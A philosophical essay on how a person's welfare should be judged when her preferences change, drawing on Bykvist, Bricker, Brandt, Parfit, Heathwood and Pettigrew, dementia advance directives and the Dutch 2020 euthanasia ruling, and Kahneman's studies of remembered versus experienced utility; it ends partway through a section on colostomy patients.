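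"Actual" could also refer only to this world, even when we are discussing what would have happened in another. Her choice would then not change the standard. But we sometimes want to compare two lives that a child might have led, and a child who was never conceived has no preferences in this world. Even for someone who does exist, we would have to judge any other life she might have led by the character she has in this one, however different her character would have been. Much of the appeal of basing welfare on preferences was that it allowed for such differences.

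Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, had already found a further difficulty with judging a life by the preferences of the person who leads it. He called a life prudent if it best satisfied the person's own preferences, whether or not the person could have known in advance that it would. Let U_w(v) be the value that someone living in world w assigns to the life he would have in world v. One might then say that his life in w is ideally prudent if

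U_w(w) ≥ U_w(v) for every world v he could have brought about.

A person passes this test if no number in his row of Bykvist's grid is higher than the one for his own life. Bricker imagines a pill that turns a man into the willing slave of a wicked master and also makes him always prefer what happens to what could have happened. The man rates his miserable life at, say, −10 but every alternative at −20, so he passes. If he had refused the pill, his life would have been worth 10 by the preferences he would have had then. Bricker adds that a race of people born with this bias could never fail the test, however badly they lived.

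### Using more of the grid

Many economists, and philosophers influenced by them, would give up World-Bound Well-Being and keep Dominance, since they think that only comparisons between lives matter. They could defend this on the last grid by saying that if the woman stayed unmarried, she would regret not having married. But suppose she would detest both lives in one case and favour both in the other:

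| | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in A | −20 | −20 |
| Her attitudes in B | 20 | 20 |

Whichever life she led, she would not prefer one to the other and would have nothing to regret. If we judge only by her preferences between the two lives, they are equally good for her, even though she would detest A while living it and favour B while living it.

Dominance can also lead to a circle when there are three lives to choose from. Suppose her rankings would be as follows:

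| Life she leads | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

She would prefer A to B whether she led A or B, B to C whether she led B or C, and C to A whether she led C or A. Dominance therefore implies that A is better for her than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Each of her rankings is transitive, and the circle arises only when we combine them, as in Condorcet's paradox of voting, where three consistent voters can produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. An adviser who relied on Dominance could not recommend any of the three lives, because each would be worse for her than one of the others.

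We could instead give each life a single value by averaging its column, which counts the attitudes of every self she might become. If we include every logically possible attitude, they seem to cancel out, as they did when Wei Dai's readers considered all possible utility functions. Restricting the average to lives that are open to her doesn't solve the problem, because adding a third life can reverse the ranking of the other two. Suppose that in both A and B she would rate A at 0 and B at 20, so B has the higher average. If we add a third life, C, in which she would rate A at 50 and B at 5, A's average rises to about 16.7 and B's falls to 15.

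| | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in A | 0 | 20 |
| Her attitudes in B | 0 | 20 |
| Her attitudes in C | 50 | 5 |
| Average | 16.7 | 15 |

A now has the higher average, because of attitudes she would have only if she chose C. Bykvist sees no reason for those attitudes to affect the comparison between A and B, since they are no better informed or more rational than her others. Averaging also doesn't help with the grid with −20 and 20, where both columns average zero.

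Bricker considered a version of this method that would add up the values that all of a person's possible selves assign to a life. He rejected it because his possible selves were "a pretty shabby lot". For every mistake he could have made, there is a possible self who made it, and he did not see why that self's opinion should count in assessing his life. He did combine the preferences that a person has at different times in one life, because he took a person's identity over time to be fundamental to prudence but did not think the same of identity across possible lives.

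The remaining possibility is to use a whole row. Dennis McKerlie, commenting on Bykvist's 2006 article, suggested that a person's welfare might depend partly on how she regards the lives she has missed. His example is someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never writing a book that expressed his best ideas. Suppose a person would favour A and B at 5 each while living them. In A she would put B at 2, but in B she would put A at 10. She would regret choosing B but not A, so A seems better for her.

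One way to include regret is to subtract the gap between the life she leads and the one she ranks highest. A then keeps its 5 and B falls to 0. But this makes the comparison between A and B depend on other lives, as the following grid shows. She has the same attitudes to A and B in both rows.

| | Life A | Life B | Life C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in A | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Her attitudes in B | 0 | 20 | 100 |

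Without C, A scores 0 − 20 = −20 and B scores 20. With C, A still scores −20, but B scores 20 − 80 = −60. B is now worse than A and no longer good for her, although she would favour it while living it. C can have this effect even if it is a life that nobody could bring about.

Bykvist also makes the simpler objection that subtracting regret would count it twice. His numbers represent what a person thinks of her life as a whole, including any regret it contains. If she would favour B at 5 despite regretting A, the 5 already includes that regret.

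McKerlie also suggested that it might be bad for a person to have unsatisfied favourable attitudes. But suppose she leads the life she likes best, which she favours at 10, and also favours nine other lives at 9 each. If we subtract all the unsatisfied attitudes from the satisfied one, that life scores 10 − 81 = −71. Bykvist replies that the absence of something good is not itself bad. We could instead subtract only her attitudes towards lives she ranks above her own, which would leave this life at 10. He then asks how missing a better life could make things worse for someone who doesn't mind missing it.

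### The diagonal answer

Bykvist's own solution uses one number from each row, her attitude to the life she would be leading. These numbers lie on the diagonal from the top left of the grid to the bottom right. If she would favour A when living A more than she would favour B when living B, then A is better for her. A life she would favour while living it is better than one she would be indifferent to, and both are better than one she would disfavour. Of two lives she would disfavour, the one she would disfavour less is better.

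The fiddler's life is therefore better than the philosopher's, by 8 to 0. For the woman who would become a perfectionist, unmarried life is better by 6 to −2, and on the grid that produced the contradiction it is better by 6 to 0. Her choice does not change these verdicts, and she can use them before choosing if she can predict her attitudes. Bykvist concludes that it doesn't matter how she would have felt about a life if she had never led it.

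Bricker had reached a similar view. His final test for a prudent life is

U_w(w) ≥ U_v(v) for every world v the person could have brought about.

Unlike his earlier formula, this one has on its right side the preferences the person would have in v. Bricker applies the test to a would-be philosopher who must choose between his only job offer, in the Black Hills of Wyoming, and driving a taxi in New York. Country life appals him now and still would if he became a driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer cattle to car horns and a rodeo to a symphony, and he would be far more satisfied with his life than he would be as a driver. Bricker thinks moving would be prudent. Bykvist notes that Allan Gibbard had also discussed similar examples in an essay about interpersonal comparisons.

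Bricker also allows a person's attitudes to vary during a life. He averages the values she assigns to a life at each time between her birth and her death, and uses an example to show why adding them would be a mistake. A man can live for 51 years, the last in severe decline, or for 50 years without that final year. At every time in either life, he values the longer one at 100 and the shorter one at 101. Adding the values for each year gives 51 × 100 = 5,100 for the longer life and 50 × 101 = 5,050 for the shorter one, so the longer life ranks higher although he never prefers it. Averaging gives 100 for the longer life and 101 for the shorter one, so the shorter life ranks higher.

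People seldom choose a whole life at once. For Bricker, an act is prudent if it keeps open the best life still available, and the person must then choose well again later to get that life. This could be poor advice for someone who can predict that she will choose badly later. Suppose Hammond's potential addict would have the best life, by Bricker's test, if he tried a drug and then stopped. Trying it is then prudent because he could still stop afterwards, even if he can foresee that he won't.

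### Costs and objections

Anyone who accepts the diagonal answer must give up Dominance. On the grid that produced the contradiction, an adviser who follows Bykvist will recommend unmarried life, but the woman will prefer married life whichever she leads. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, asks that each person be able, as far as is reasonable, to recognize a public standard of welfare as giving the things she wants the importance she gives them. Each number on the diagonal might meet that condition, since it reflects the priorities she would have in that life. The ranking of the two lives is harder for her to recognize as her own, because she would disagree with it in either life.

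McKerlie questioned how much we should conclude from a case in which a man would prefer marriage whether or not he married, but would hate his life if married and love it if unmarried. Bykvist finds it obvious that he should stay unmarried. McKerlie suggested that this confidence might come from thinking that comparative preferences have no weight against a person's attitudes to the life he leads. We could agree with Bykvist about this case and still give such preferences a little weight. Suppose a woman would favour lives A and B equally while living them, but would prefer A to B in either life. The diagonal answer makes the two lives equally good for her, but it seems natural to let her preference for A break the tie.

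Unfortunately, breaking ties this way can bring back the circle. Suppose she would favour each of three lives at 5 while living it, and her rankings would be the ones in the circular example:

| | Life A | Life B | Life C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in A | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Her attitudes in B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Her attitudes in C | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Every pair of lives is tied on the diagonal, where each life is judged by the preferences it would bring. If Dominance breaks the ties, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bykvist at least avoids this cycle, because he gives the person's comparative preferences no role.

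The diagonal answer also requires us to compare how strongly she would favour different lives. In the examples so far, the signs on the diagonal were enough whenever there was a winner, because she would favour one life while living it and would be indifferent to the other or disfavour it. Aneri's choice is harder because she would be content in either job. If zero stands for indifference, her expected utilities from the opening example give this grid:

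| | Conservation | Police work |
|---|---|---|
| Her values as a conservation officer | 7 | 4 |
| Her values as a police officer | 4.5 | 8 |

Police work scores higher on the diagonal, 8 to 7. But halving both numbers in the second row preserves their signs and the preferences they represent, while reducing police work's diagonal score to 4. Conservation then scores higher, 7 to 4. Comparing the diagonal scores therefore requires a common unit for her two possible selves, as well as a shared point of indifference.

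Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also proposes measuring how much someone favours a life by how strongly she prefers it to something she is indifferent to, so that comparing two favourable attitudes means comparing the sizes of two preferences. People who care only about comparative preferences also need to compare those sizes when a person's possible selves disagree about which life is better. Bricker thinks that comparing possible selves is no more troublesome than comparing the same person at different times, since someone can change as much within one life as between two. These are fair replies to rival theories that need similar comparisons, but they don't provide the unit that would settle Aneri's choice.

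Another worry is that someone could score well on the diagonal because of how she became content. Bricker considers a complacency pill, which makes people satisfied with whatever happens. His test seems to imply that taking it would be prudent. He answers that so sharp a break in a person's preferences is tantamount to death, so the satisfied person afterwards would not be the one who took the pill. That might explain our reluctance to take a pill that works overnight, but it is less convincing for one that takes thirty years to work. It also raises the question of whether the philosopher in Wyoming is still the same person, since the philosopher's tastes change extensively too. Bricker suspects that identity comes in degrees, and says that a full theory would have to include those degrees in the calculation.

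Moreno criticizes a later use of the diagonal, in which Bykvist compares periods of a single life. In one of Moreno's examples, a young person dislikes the fact that she will own a certain ring when she is old. Moreno sees no reason to ignore this dislike when we ask how well off she is in her youth, because she really will own the ring. By contrast, someone who loves grapes now but knows that she won't when she is old probably doesn't care whether she eats them in old age. Moreno thinks the diagonal looks convincing because we tend to imagine attitudes like the one about grapes.

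The criticism is weaker when the choice is between rival lives. A philosopher in Oxford who dislikes the idea of playing the fiddle in Sweden will never do so, so her dislike does not go unsatisfied, whereas the young person's dislike of the ring does. If she longed for Sweden instead, her longing would go unsatisfied, but this is again McKerlie's suggestion that unsatisfied favourable attitudes are bad for a person.

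Bykvist's grid also omits the preferences Aneri has when she chooses. She has these whichever job she takes, but the grid gives her one set of attitudes for her whole life as a conservation officer and another for her whole life as a police officer. Bykvist says that his solution does not deal with conflicts between preferences at different times. Bricker's averaging does, and it weights her present values by how long she holds them. Suppose that she lives for sixty years either way, that the numbers in her grid share a scale, and that conservation work would not change her values. Conservation then scores 7. If she holds her present values for ten years before police work changes them, police work scores (10 × 4 + 50 × 8) ÷ 60, or about 7.3. If she holds them for twenty years, it scores about 6.7. On Bricker's test, she should join the police only if she would hold her present values for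 less than a quarter of her life.

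## Past, present and future preferences

On Bricker's test, a wish someone held for twenty years counts twice as much as an equally strong wish she held for ten, even if she gave up both long ago. Few people think about their own lives this way. To see whether they should, we can separate when a person wants something from when she wants it to happen, as Richard Hare did in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Erik, whose pension scheme offered him a theme-park trip at ninety, may want a rollercoaster ride today, which Hare calls a now-for-now desire. If he also wants now to ride one when he is ninety, he has a now-for-then desire. At ninety, he will probably want something quieter for that day, which is a then-for-then desire.

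Hare thought that a prudent person tries to satisfy her now-for-now and then-for-then desires and ignores her now-for-then desires when they conflict with these. On this view, Erik should turn the trip down. In a later passage that Pettigrew quotes, Hare considered past desires. A classical scholar who is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature gets an unexpected offer of work as an engine driver, his greatest ambition as a small boy. By Hare's rule, he should give that ambition no weight, because it was a now-for-then desire that he no longer shares.

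This seems right about trains, but it needs justification. If a person's welfare consists in getting what he wants, the boy's wish was as real as the scholar's, and taking the job would satisfy it.

### Brandt's argument

Richard Brandt defended a desire theory of welfare in 1979 but later concluded that nobody could state one satisfactorily. He explained why in "Two Concepts of Utility", his chapter in Miller and Williams's collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982).

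1. An event satisfies someone's desire if it is what she wanted, whether or not she hears of it or feels pleased.
2. People want the same thing more at some times than at others, and sometimes come to dislike what they once wanted.
3. To work out which of two acts would satisfy her desires more, we therefore need a rule about which times to count.
4. Every available rule is arbitrary or has consequences that are hard to accept.
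5. So there is no plausible account of what it would be to maximize her desire satisfaction.

Brandt spends most of his effort on the fourth step. He imagines choosing between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle for his son's twentieth birthday. From age 6 to 18, the son's desire for a bicycle has a strength of 10, and he has no interest in a lexicon. From 19 he is keen on Greek, so his desire for the lexicon rises to 15 and his desire for the bicycle falls to 5. Some time after the birthday, his interest in Greek fades and his desire for the lexicon drops to 1, while his desire for the bicycle stays at 5.

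To get totals, we can suppose that the first period lasts twelve years, the enthusiasm for Greek lasts from a year before the birthday to a year after it, the son then lives another fifty years, and the numbers for different years are on the same scale.

| Desires counted | Lexicon | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| At every time in his life | 80 | 380 |
| From the birthday onwards | 65 | 255 |
| On the birthday only | 15 | 5 |

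Brandt objects to all three ways of counting. If we count every time, the bicycle gets 120 of its points from the son's childhood, including days when he never thought about bicycles. It gets more points from future days when he will be glad he had one only in the sense that he would say so if asked. Brandt also thinks it would be strange for a person to decide what to do for himself based on what he wanted ten years ago.

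Leaving out past desires avoids this, but Brandt sees no good reason for a desire theorist to do so. A hedonist has a reason, since nothing we do now can make someone's past happier, but by the first premise we can now satisfy a past desire. Brandt takes an example from Derek Parfit and James Griffin, in which a man rejected his religious upbringing and for most of his life wanted nobody to call a priest when he was dying. On his deathbed he weakens, as he had feared he would, and asks for one. If only present and future desires count, we should send for the priest, and some people will be uncomfortable with that.

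Leaving out future desires as well creates its own problem. A couple might badly want an expensive wedding, both when they plan it and on the day, and then wish for years that they had bought furniture instead. We also can't simply defer to a person's last opinion of his life. Somebody might enjoy a gift for decades and then wish, shortly before he dies, that he had lived a spartan life of intellectual achievement. Brandt doesn't think this would show that the gift was a mistake.

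He preferred a happiness theory, on which we can plot how happy the son would be at each moment with either gift and compare the areas under the two curves. Later regrets would count only when they made the son unhappy.

Brandt's argument shows less than he concludes. Each row of the table has a maximum, so "satisfy his desires as far as possible" has several definite meanings, but the desire theorist lacks a reason for choosing one of them. Brandt himself suggests that she could apply her theory only to desires that stay roughly stable, and accept that it gives no answer elsewhere. This restriction would be sensible for choices like birthday presents, but it would leave out Aneri and everyone else whose choice of life will change what they want.

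Counting only fully informed desires wouldn't help, since these can change too, as Heathwood notes in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006). Brandt's happiness theory probably also has to choose which times count. He defines an enjoyable experience as one that makes a person want it to continue. He therefore counts people's desires about an experience while they are having it, and ignores what they wanted beforehand. If that is a good rule for experiences, a desire theorist can ask why she may not use it for everything else.

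### The poet and the nobleman

An example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is useful for testing the possible rules. When Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He did lose it, and he asks whether his earlier desire still gives him a reason to write poems.

The other example is a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her to consent, and tells her that if he ever does, she should regard the man asking as someone else. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit used the case mainly to discuss whether the older man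 can release his wife from the promise, and suggested that he can do so only if he is closely connected psychologically to the young man she made it to.

If only present preferences count, the poet has no reason to write poems. The young nobleman should sign the document, his older self should try to get it revoked, and his wife gets no guidance about which of them to obey. Heathwood shows that the rule also goes wrong in simpler cases. If someone wants to play pushpin today but will want poetry on every later day of his life, we don't benefit him by giving him pushpin permanently. A defender might answer that most people now want their later wishes to count, but that doesn't help people who lack this preference. Erik, for example, might not care at all about what becomes of him at ninety.

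Temporal neutrality is the view that the time at which a benefit occurs makes no difference in itself to its importance. This view doesn't imply that desires from all times count equally, although people sometimes think it does. Someone can be neutral about when benefits occur and still deny that satisfying a desire the person no longer has is a benefit.

The rule also has strange implications. If for thirty years Parfit wanted to write poetry, and for the twenty he has left he will want to do philosophy, and each desire has a strength of 8, then poetry scores 240 and philosophy 160. Under the rule, he should spend his remaining years writing poems he has no wish to write. If he had forty years left, philosophy would score 320 and he should do philosophy. The peasants' claim to the land would likewise depend on how many years the nobleman had been a socialist.

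Heathwood's answer to Brandt is that a desire counts only if the person has it at the time it is satisfied. This condition, called concurrence, is close to Hare's rule. If Heathwood has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week beforehand his tastes change permanently to easy listening, concurrence implies that we should play easy listening. It also implies that he is better off with a lifetime of poetry than a lifetime of pushpin. Parfit would not benefit from writing poems now. The nobleman would not benefit from the transfer of his land, because he no longer wants it when it happens.

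Concurrence is a problem for people who want things that can only come later. A scientist who hopes that experiments will confirm her theory after her death can never have this hope satisfied while she holds it. Heathwood admits that it is unclear whether a present desire about the future can ever be concurrently satisfied. He leaves the matter there because he prefers another theory, on which a person is well off to the extent that she believes she is getting what she wants. A person can hold a belief and a desire about the future at the same time. On this theory, believing that he would be a poet was good for the young Parfit while he believed it and wanted it, even though he turned out to be wrong. The nobleman benefited from his wife's promise on the day she made it. Her keeping it twenty years later would add nothing to his welfare, then or earlier. If she ought to keep it, the reason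 must be something other than his welfare, as Heathwood says of carrying out the wishes of the dead.

The remaining position is that a past desire still counts if it did not depend on the person continuing to have it. Bykvist argues that personal ideals are typically like this. He wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then. The boy who wanted to drive trains presumably wanted to do so only if he would still like it. This rule explains why the boy's ambition has lapsed while Parfit's might not have. The young nobleman has the strongest case under this rule, because he took legal steps to have his wish carried out after he had lost it.

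But a desire can be unconditional without deserving any authority. A teenager may want never to own a lawnmower, whatever he later thinks. The older nobleman's desires can be unconditional too, if he would want his children to have the land even had he remained a socialist. Asking which desires he would rather have doesn't help, since the young man would prefer his socialism and the older man may well prefer having outgrown it. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) makes the related point that if rational people stick to the plans they adopt, someone whose plan covered his whole life could never rationally act on a new preference.

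Pettigrew also thinks that past values sometimes count, but for a different reason. He first rejects the case of the dying sceptic as evidence. Brandt had suggested that we could ignore the man's wish for a priest because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that if we ignore this wish, and past wishes are irrelevant too, the man has no wishes left to guide us. He suspects that the man's values haven't changed, and that terror is interfering with his ability to act on them. To test this, he describes Brenda, an atheist who expects to live for many years when she visits the Vatican and is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* that she becomes a believer. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Hardly anyone would refuse her, although she had been an atheist for as long as the sceptic had been one.

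Pettigrew's own example is Roshni, who is undecided about university and knows that her late grandmother wanted her to go. Her grandmother took hard manual work to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wish decide the matter. Pettigrew argues that a person may treat her own past selves in the same way. Blandine spent years practising instruments and studying so that she could support herself as a musician, then suddenly lost interest in music and now wants to be a physicist. She owes her university place to the work of a past self who wanted to make music. Pettigrew concludes that she may give that earlier wish some weight, and that people who justly benefit from certain sacrifices are sometimes obliged to give weight to the wishes of those who made them. Deciding how much weight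 to give is a further problem that requires numbers.

Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that someone can have an obligation that nobody is entitled to enforce. His principle also distinguishes Parfit's two cases. If the young poet Parfit spent years learning to write and the older philosopher profits from it, the poet has some claim on the philosopher. The young nobleman has given up nothing that benefits his older self, since the estates come from his family, so he has the weaker claim even though his desire was more emphatic.

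### When a satisfied desire benefits someone

Anyone who thinks that satisfying a past desire benefits a person faces the question of when it benefits her. Dale Dorsey gives the example of someone who wants, in January 2010, to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he comes to hate the idea, but in 2012 somebody forces him up the mountain. The climb does not seem to benefit him in 2012. Dorsey argues that a satisfied desire benefits a person when he has the desire, so if the climb benefits him at all, it does so in 2010. His reason is that something can be good for a person at a given time only if it fits with what the person cares about then.

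This sounds like changing the past, but a defender can reply that nothing about 2010 changes in 2012. It was already true in 2010 that the man would climb Everest, though nobody could have known it, just as it was true at Einstein's birth that he would win a Nobel Prize. Bruckner (2013), in *Present Desire Satisfaction and Past Well-Being*, reaches the same conclusion in steps. Many desires take time to satisfy, and we are better off during that time. Once we accept this, he argues, we should also accept that a larger gap can separate the benefit from the event that completes the desire's satisfaction. The blog post *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) also favours placing the benefit at the time of the desire. If we carry out a wish that someone has lost, it is natural to say that we do it for the sake of the person who had it. The post doubts, though, that benefits need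 to have dates at all.

In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo (2025) accepts half of Dorsey's answer. At twenty-one, Gary longs to live in Japan and joins a Japanese company, hoping it will send him there. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, and at thirty the company posts him to Japan for two years. Choo thinks living there benefits Gary neither at thirty, when he doesn't care, nor at twenty-one, when he hadn't got what he wanted. But Choo also describes Helen, who sang karaoke as a student without caring how well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well in those days. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty.

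Choo therefore holds that a person benefits at the time of her desire if what she wants has already happened or is happening, and doesn't benefit at all if it happens only after she has stopped wanting it. This view fits Dorsey's requirement that the person must care at the time, and Eden Lin's principle that a benefit can't occur before all its conditions are met. Concurrence satisfies both too, but it implies that Helen doesn't benefit.

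Gary's case is less decisive than it looks, because he probably wanted to live in Japan only if he would still want to when he got there. If so, his wish was conditional and remains unsatisfied, so everyone can agree that he gains nothing. The nobleman's wish had no such condition, so it is less obvious that the transfer of the land does nothing for his younger self, who arranged it. But this may be because we admire what he wanted for the peasants, which is separate from whether he benefits.

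If Dorsey is right about when a benefit occurs, we can still make the earlier years of someone's life better by doing what she wanted at the time, even after she has forgotten that she wanted it.

### Dementia and advance directives

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he visited regularly. She seemed to enjoy mystery novels, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she painted happily. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Ronald Dworkin discussed her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that years earlier, while mentally competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Now she has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

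Dworkin argued that the document should prevail, partly on grounds of autonomy. He thought that we let people make choices that may be bad for them so that they can shape their lives by their own sense of what matters. On his view, someone who can no longer form such a view of her life has lost the ability that the right to autonomy protects. Her present wishes therefore do not count as a change of mind that could cancel the document, and her last competent decision stands.

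The other part of Dworkin's argument concerns Margo's good. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a novel or avoiding pain, from critical interests in having the kind of life one thinks worth having. A person can have a critical interest in not ending her life in dependence and confusion, and she doesn't lose it by forgetting it. Treating Margo would serve her experiential interests, but on Dworkin's view it could make her life as a whole worse. He allowed that we might be unable to bring ourselves to let her die, but denied that treating her would respect her autonomy.

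The rules discussed above have different implications for Margo. Under both Hare's rule and concurrence, doctors should treat her, since she now enjoys her life and no longer wants what she requested in the document. On Heathwood's preferred theory, the document benefited her while she took comfort from it, but following it now would not benefit her. On Dorsey's view, following it could make her earlier years go better, but whoever decides would still have to weigh this against the years of contentment she would lose.

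In a 1995 reply to Dworkin, Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people organize their lives around critical interests in the way he supposed, since many take life as it comes. People who sign advance directives also tend to know little about what dementia will be like for them, and once it is advanced they can't reconsider, whereas a competent patient can do so up to the last moment. Above all, the patient the doctor has to treat can still enjoy things and suffer. Dresser thought the law could justifiably refuse to carry out a directive that would lead to a contented patient's death. In earlier work she had also drawn on Parfit to ask whether a severely demented patient is the same person who signed the directive, but these objections hold even if she is.

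In 1999, Agnieszka Jaworska disputed Dworkin's description of the patients. She agreed that autonomy requires being able to value things and not just desire them, but she argued that a person can value things without a grasp of her life as a whole. A person values something if she thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or if her self-respect depends on living up to it. Jaworska drew on the psychologist Steven Sabat's account of Dr B, a man with Alzheimer's who took pride in helping with Sabat's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". He needed other people's help to act on his values, but they were still his. Jaworska concluded that carers of patients like him should follow the patients' present values when these conflict with a directive.

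Her argument doesn't cover patients who have also lost this ability, and it is hard to tell from Firlik's description whether Margo had. A more recent proposal is to ask whether the patient can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, and no longer cares about it, she has changed her mind. If she can't, the old value remains her last considered view, even if she has come to care about simpler things. Margo's carers would then have to establish whether she could still understand her earlier reasons for dreading dementia, which is a more specific task than judging whether she is happy.

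### The Dutch ruling of 2020

In her document, Margo only refused treatment. The Dutch euthanasia act, in force since 2002, goes further by allowing a doctor to end the life of a patient aged sixteen or over who can no longer express her will, if she requested this in writing while competent. The other statutory conditions still apply as far as possible, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

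In 2016 a doctor acted on such a request from a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia, but a later version said it should happen when she herself thought the time had come. In the nursing home she often said that she wanted to die, but at other times she said that it wasn't yet bad enough. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman rose during the procedure, and her family helped to hold her still. Prosecutors charged the doctor, and in 2019 the district court in The Hague cleared her.

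On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that result. It held that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request covers the situation that has arisen and the doctor meets the act's other conditions. The doctor need not stick to the request's literal wording and may interpret it using what else is known about the patient's intentions. But the doctor must watch for anything in the patient's behaviour or remarks that shows her situation is not the one she had in mind. Later that year the committees that review Dutch euthanasia cases revised their code of practice to reflect the ruling.

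The court gave a patient's earlier self more authority than Dresser would, since a patient who no longer understands what euthanasia is need not confirm her request. But it did not go as far as Dworkin's argument might, because the patient must be suffering unbearably at the time. A woman as contented as Margo would not qualify, whatever she had written. Dutch doctors are also not obliged to carry out a request.

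Other legislatures have set different limits. As passed, the Belgian act of 2002 allowed doctors to act on an advance request only if the patient was irreversibly unconscious and so had no present wishes that could conflict with it. On 30 October 2024, Quebec began accepting advance requests from people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's, but a doctor there must respect a patient's refusal even after she has lost the capacity to consent.

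England and Wales have no such provision for euthanasia, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes advance refusals of treatment binding, so it bears directly on Margo's case. A person can withdraw her refusal only while she has capacity. But the refusal also ceases to be valid if she has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision, and the Act doesn't explicitly require her to have had capacity when she did it.

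## Judging an experience before, during and after it, and within a whole life

Brandt hoped to avoid conflicts between past and present desires by plotting a curve of how happy a person is at each moment. On his happiness theory, Margo's carers would compare how happy she would be with and without antibiotics, whatever she had requested in her advance directive. But people judge the same experience differently before, during and after it, so anyone who draws such a curve must decide which of these judgments to plot and how to use the curve to evaluate a whole life.

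### Experienced, remembered and predicted utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separated two meanings of "utility". An outcome's decision utility is its weight in a person's choices, and economists infer it from those choices. Its experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

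Psychologists can ask people about an experience before, during or after it. Predicted utility is how good or bad someone expects the experience to be. Instant utility is how good or bad she feels at a given moment, which she can report by turning a dial. Remembered utility is her judgment of the whole episode afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues also use total utility, which an observer calculates from the instant utilities rather than asking the person for it, in the simplest case by adding them up.

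Remembered utility can differ a lot from total utility. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series adds five more minutes of discomfort to the first. The totals are 15 and 19, so adding the ratings gives the opposite ranking. The judgments fit a peak-end rule, which averages the worst moment and the last one. By that rule the first series scores (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 and the second (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6.

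### Choosing the longer pain

The cold-water experiment tested whether this pattern would lead people to choose more pain for themselves. In the short trial, 32 male students at the University of California held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15°C, which still hurt. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. All expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

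Of the 32 students, 22 chose the longer trial. They included 17 of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, but only 5 of the other 11. These students had reported their discomfort continuously, which might have drawn their attention to the last moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without that task. This time 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial. Later experiments with unpleasant noises produced the same preference.

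Six of the students thought the longer trial was the shorter one, and nine reported no difference in duration. But their judgments of duration were only weakly related to their choices (a correlation of 0.16), so misjudged duration can't be the main explanation. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students chose the memory they disliked less, and that this was a mistake. Their best evidence comes from unpublished experiments in which people compared hypothetical versions of the two trials side by side, and almost everyone preferred the shorter one.

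A better memory is less clearly worthless in medicine. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a random half, the doctor left the tube in place for about a minute after finishing the examination. This was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before, and the group with the extra minute remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. The researchers hoped that better memories would make patients more willing to return for another examination. If they do, the extra minute might prevent far more suffering than it causes. If they don't, the extra minute lowers total utility, even though the patient gives the longer procedure a better report. The doctors didn't tell the patients about the extra minute, so the patients couldn't say whether they cared more about their total discomfort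 or their memory of it.

These experiments all involve short episodes in which people had little to do and felt either pleasure or discomfort throughout. Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may be specific to such cases. A person looking back on a career can draw on much more than its peak and its end.

### Living with a colostomy and remembering it

Illness provides a test over a longer period. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings part of the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, and the patient wears a bag to collect waste. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had had this operation, including 100 who had since had it reversed. They also surveyed 567 members of the public.

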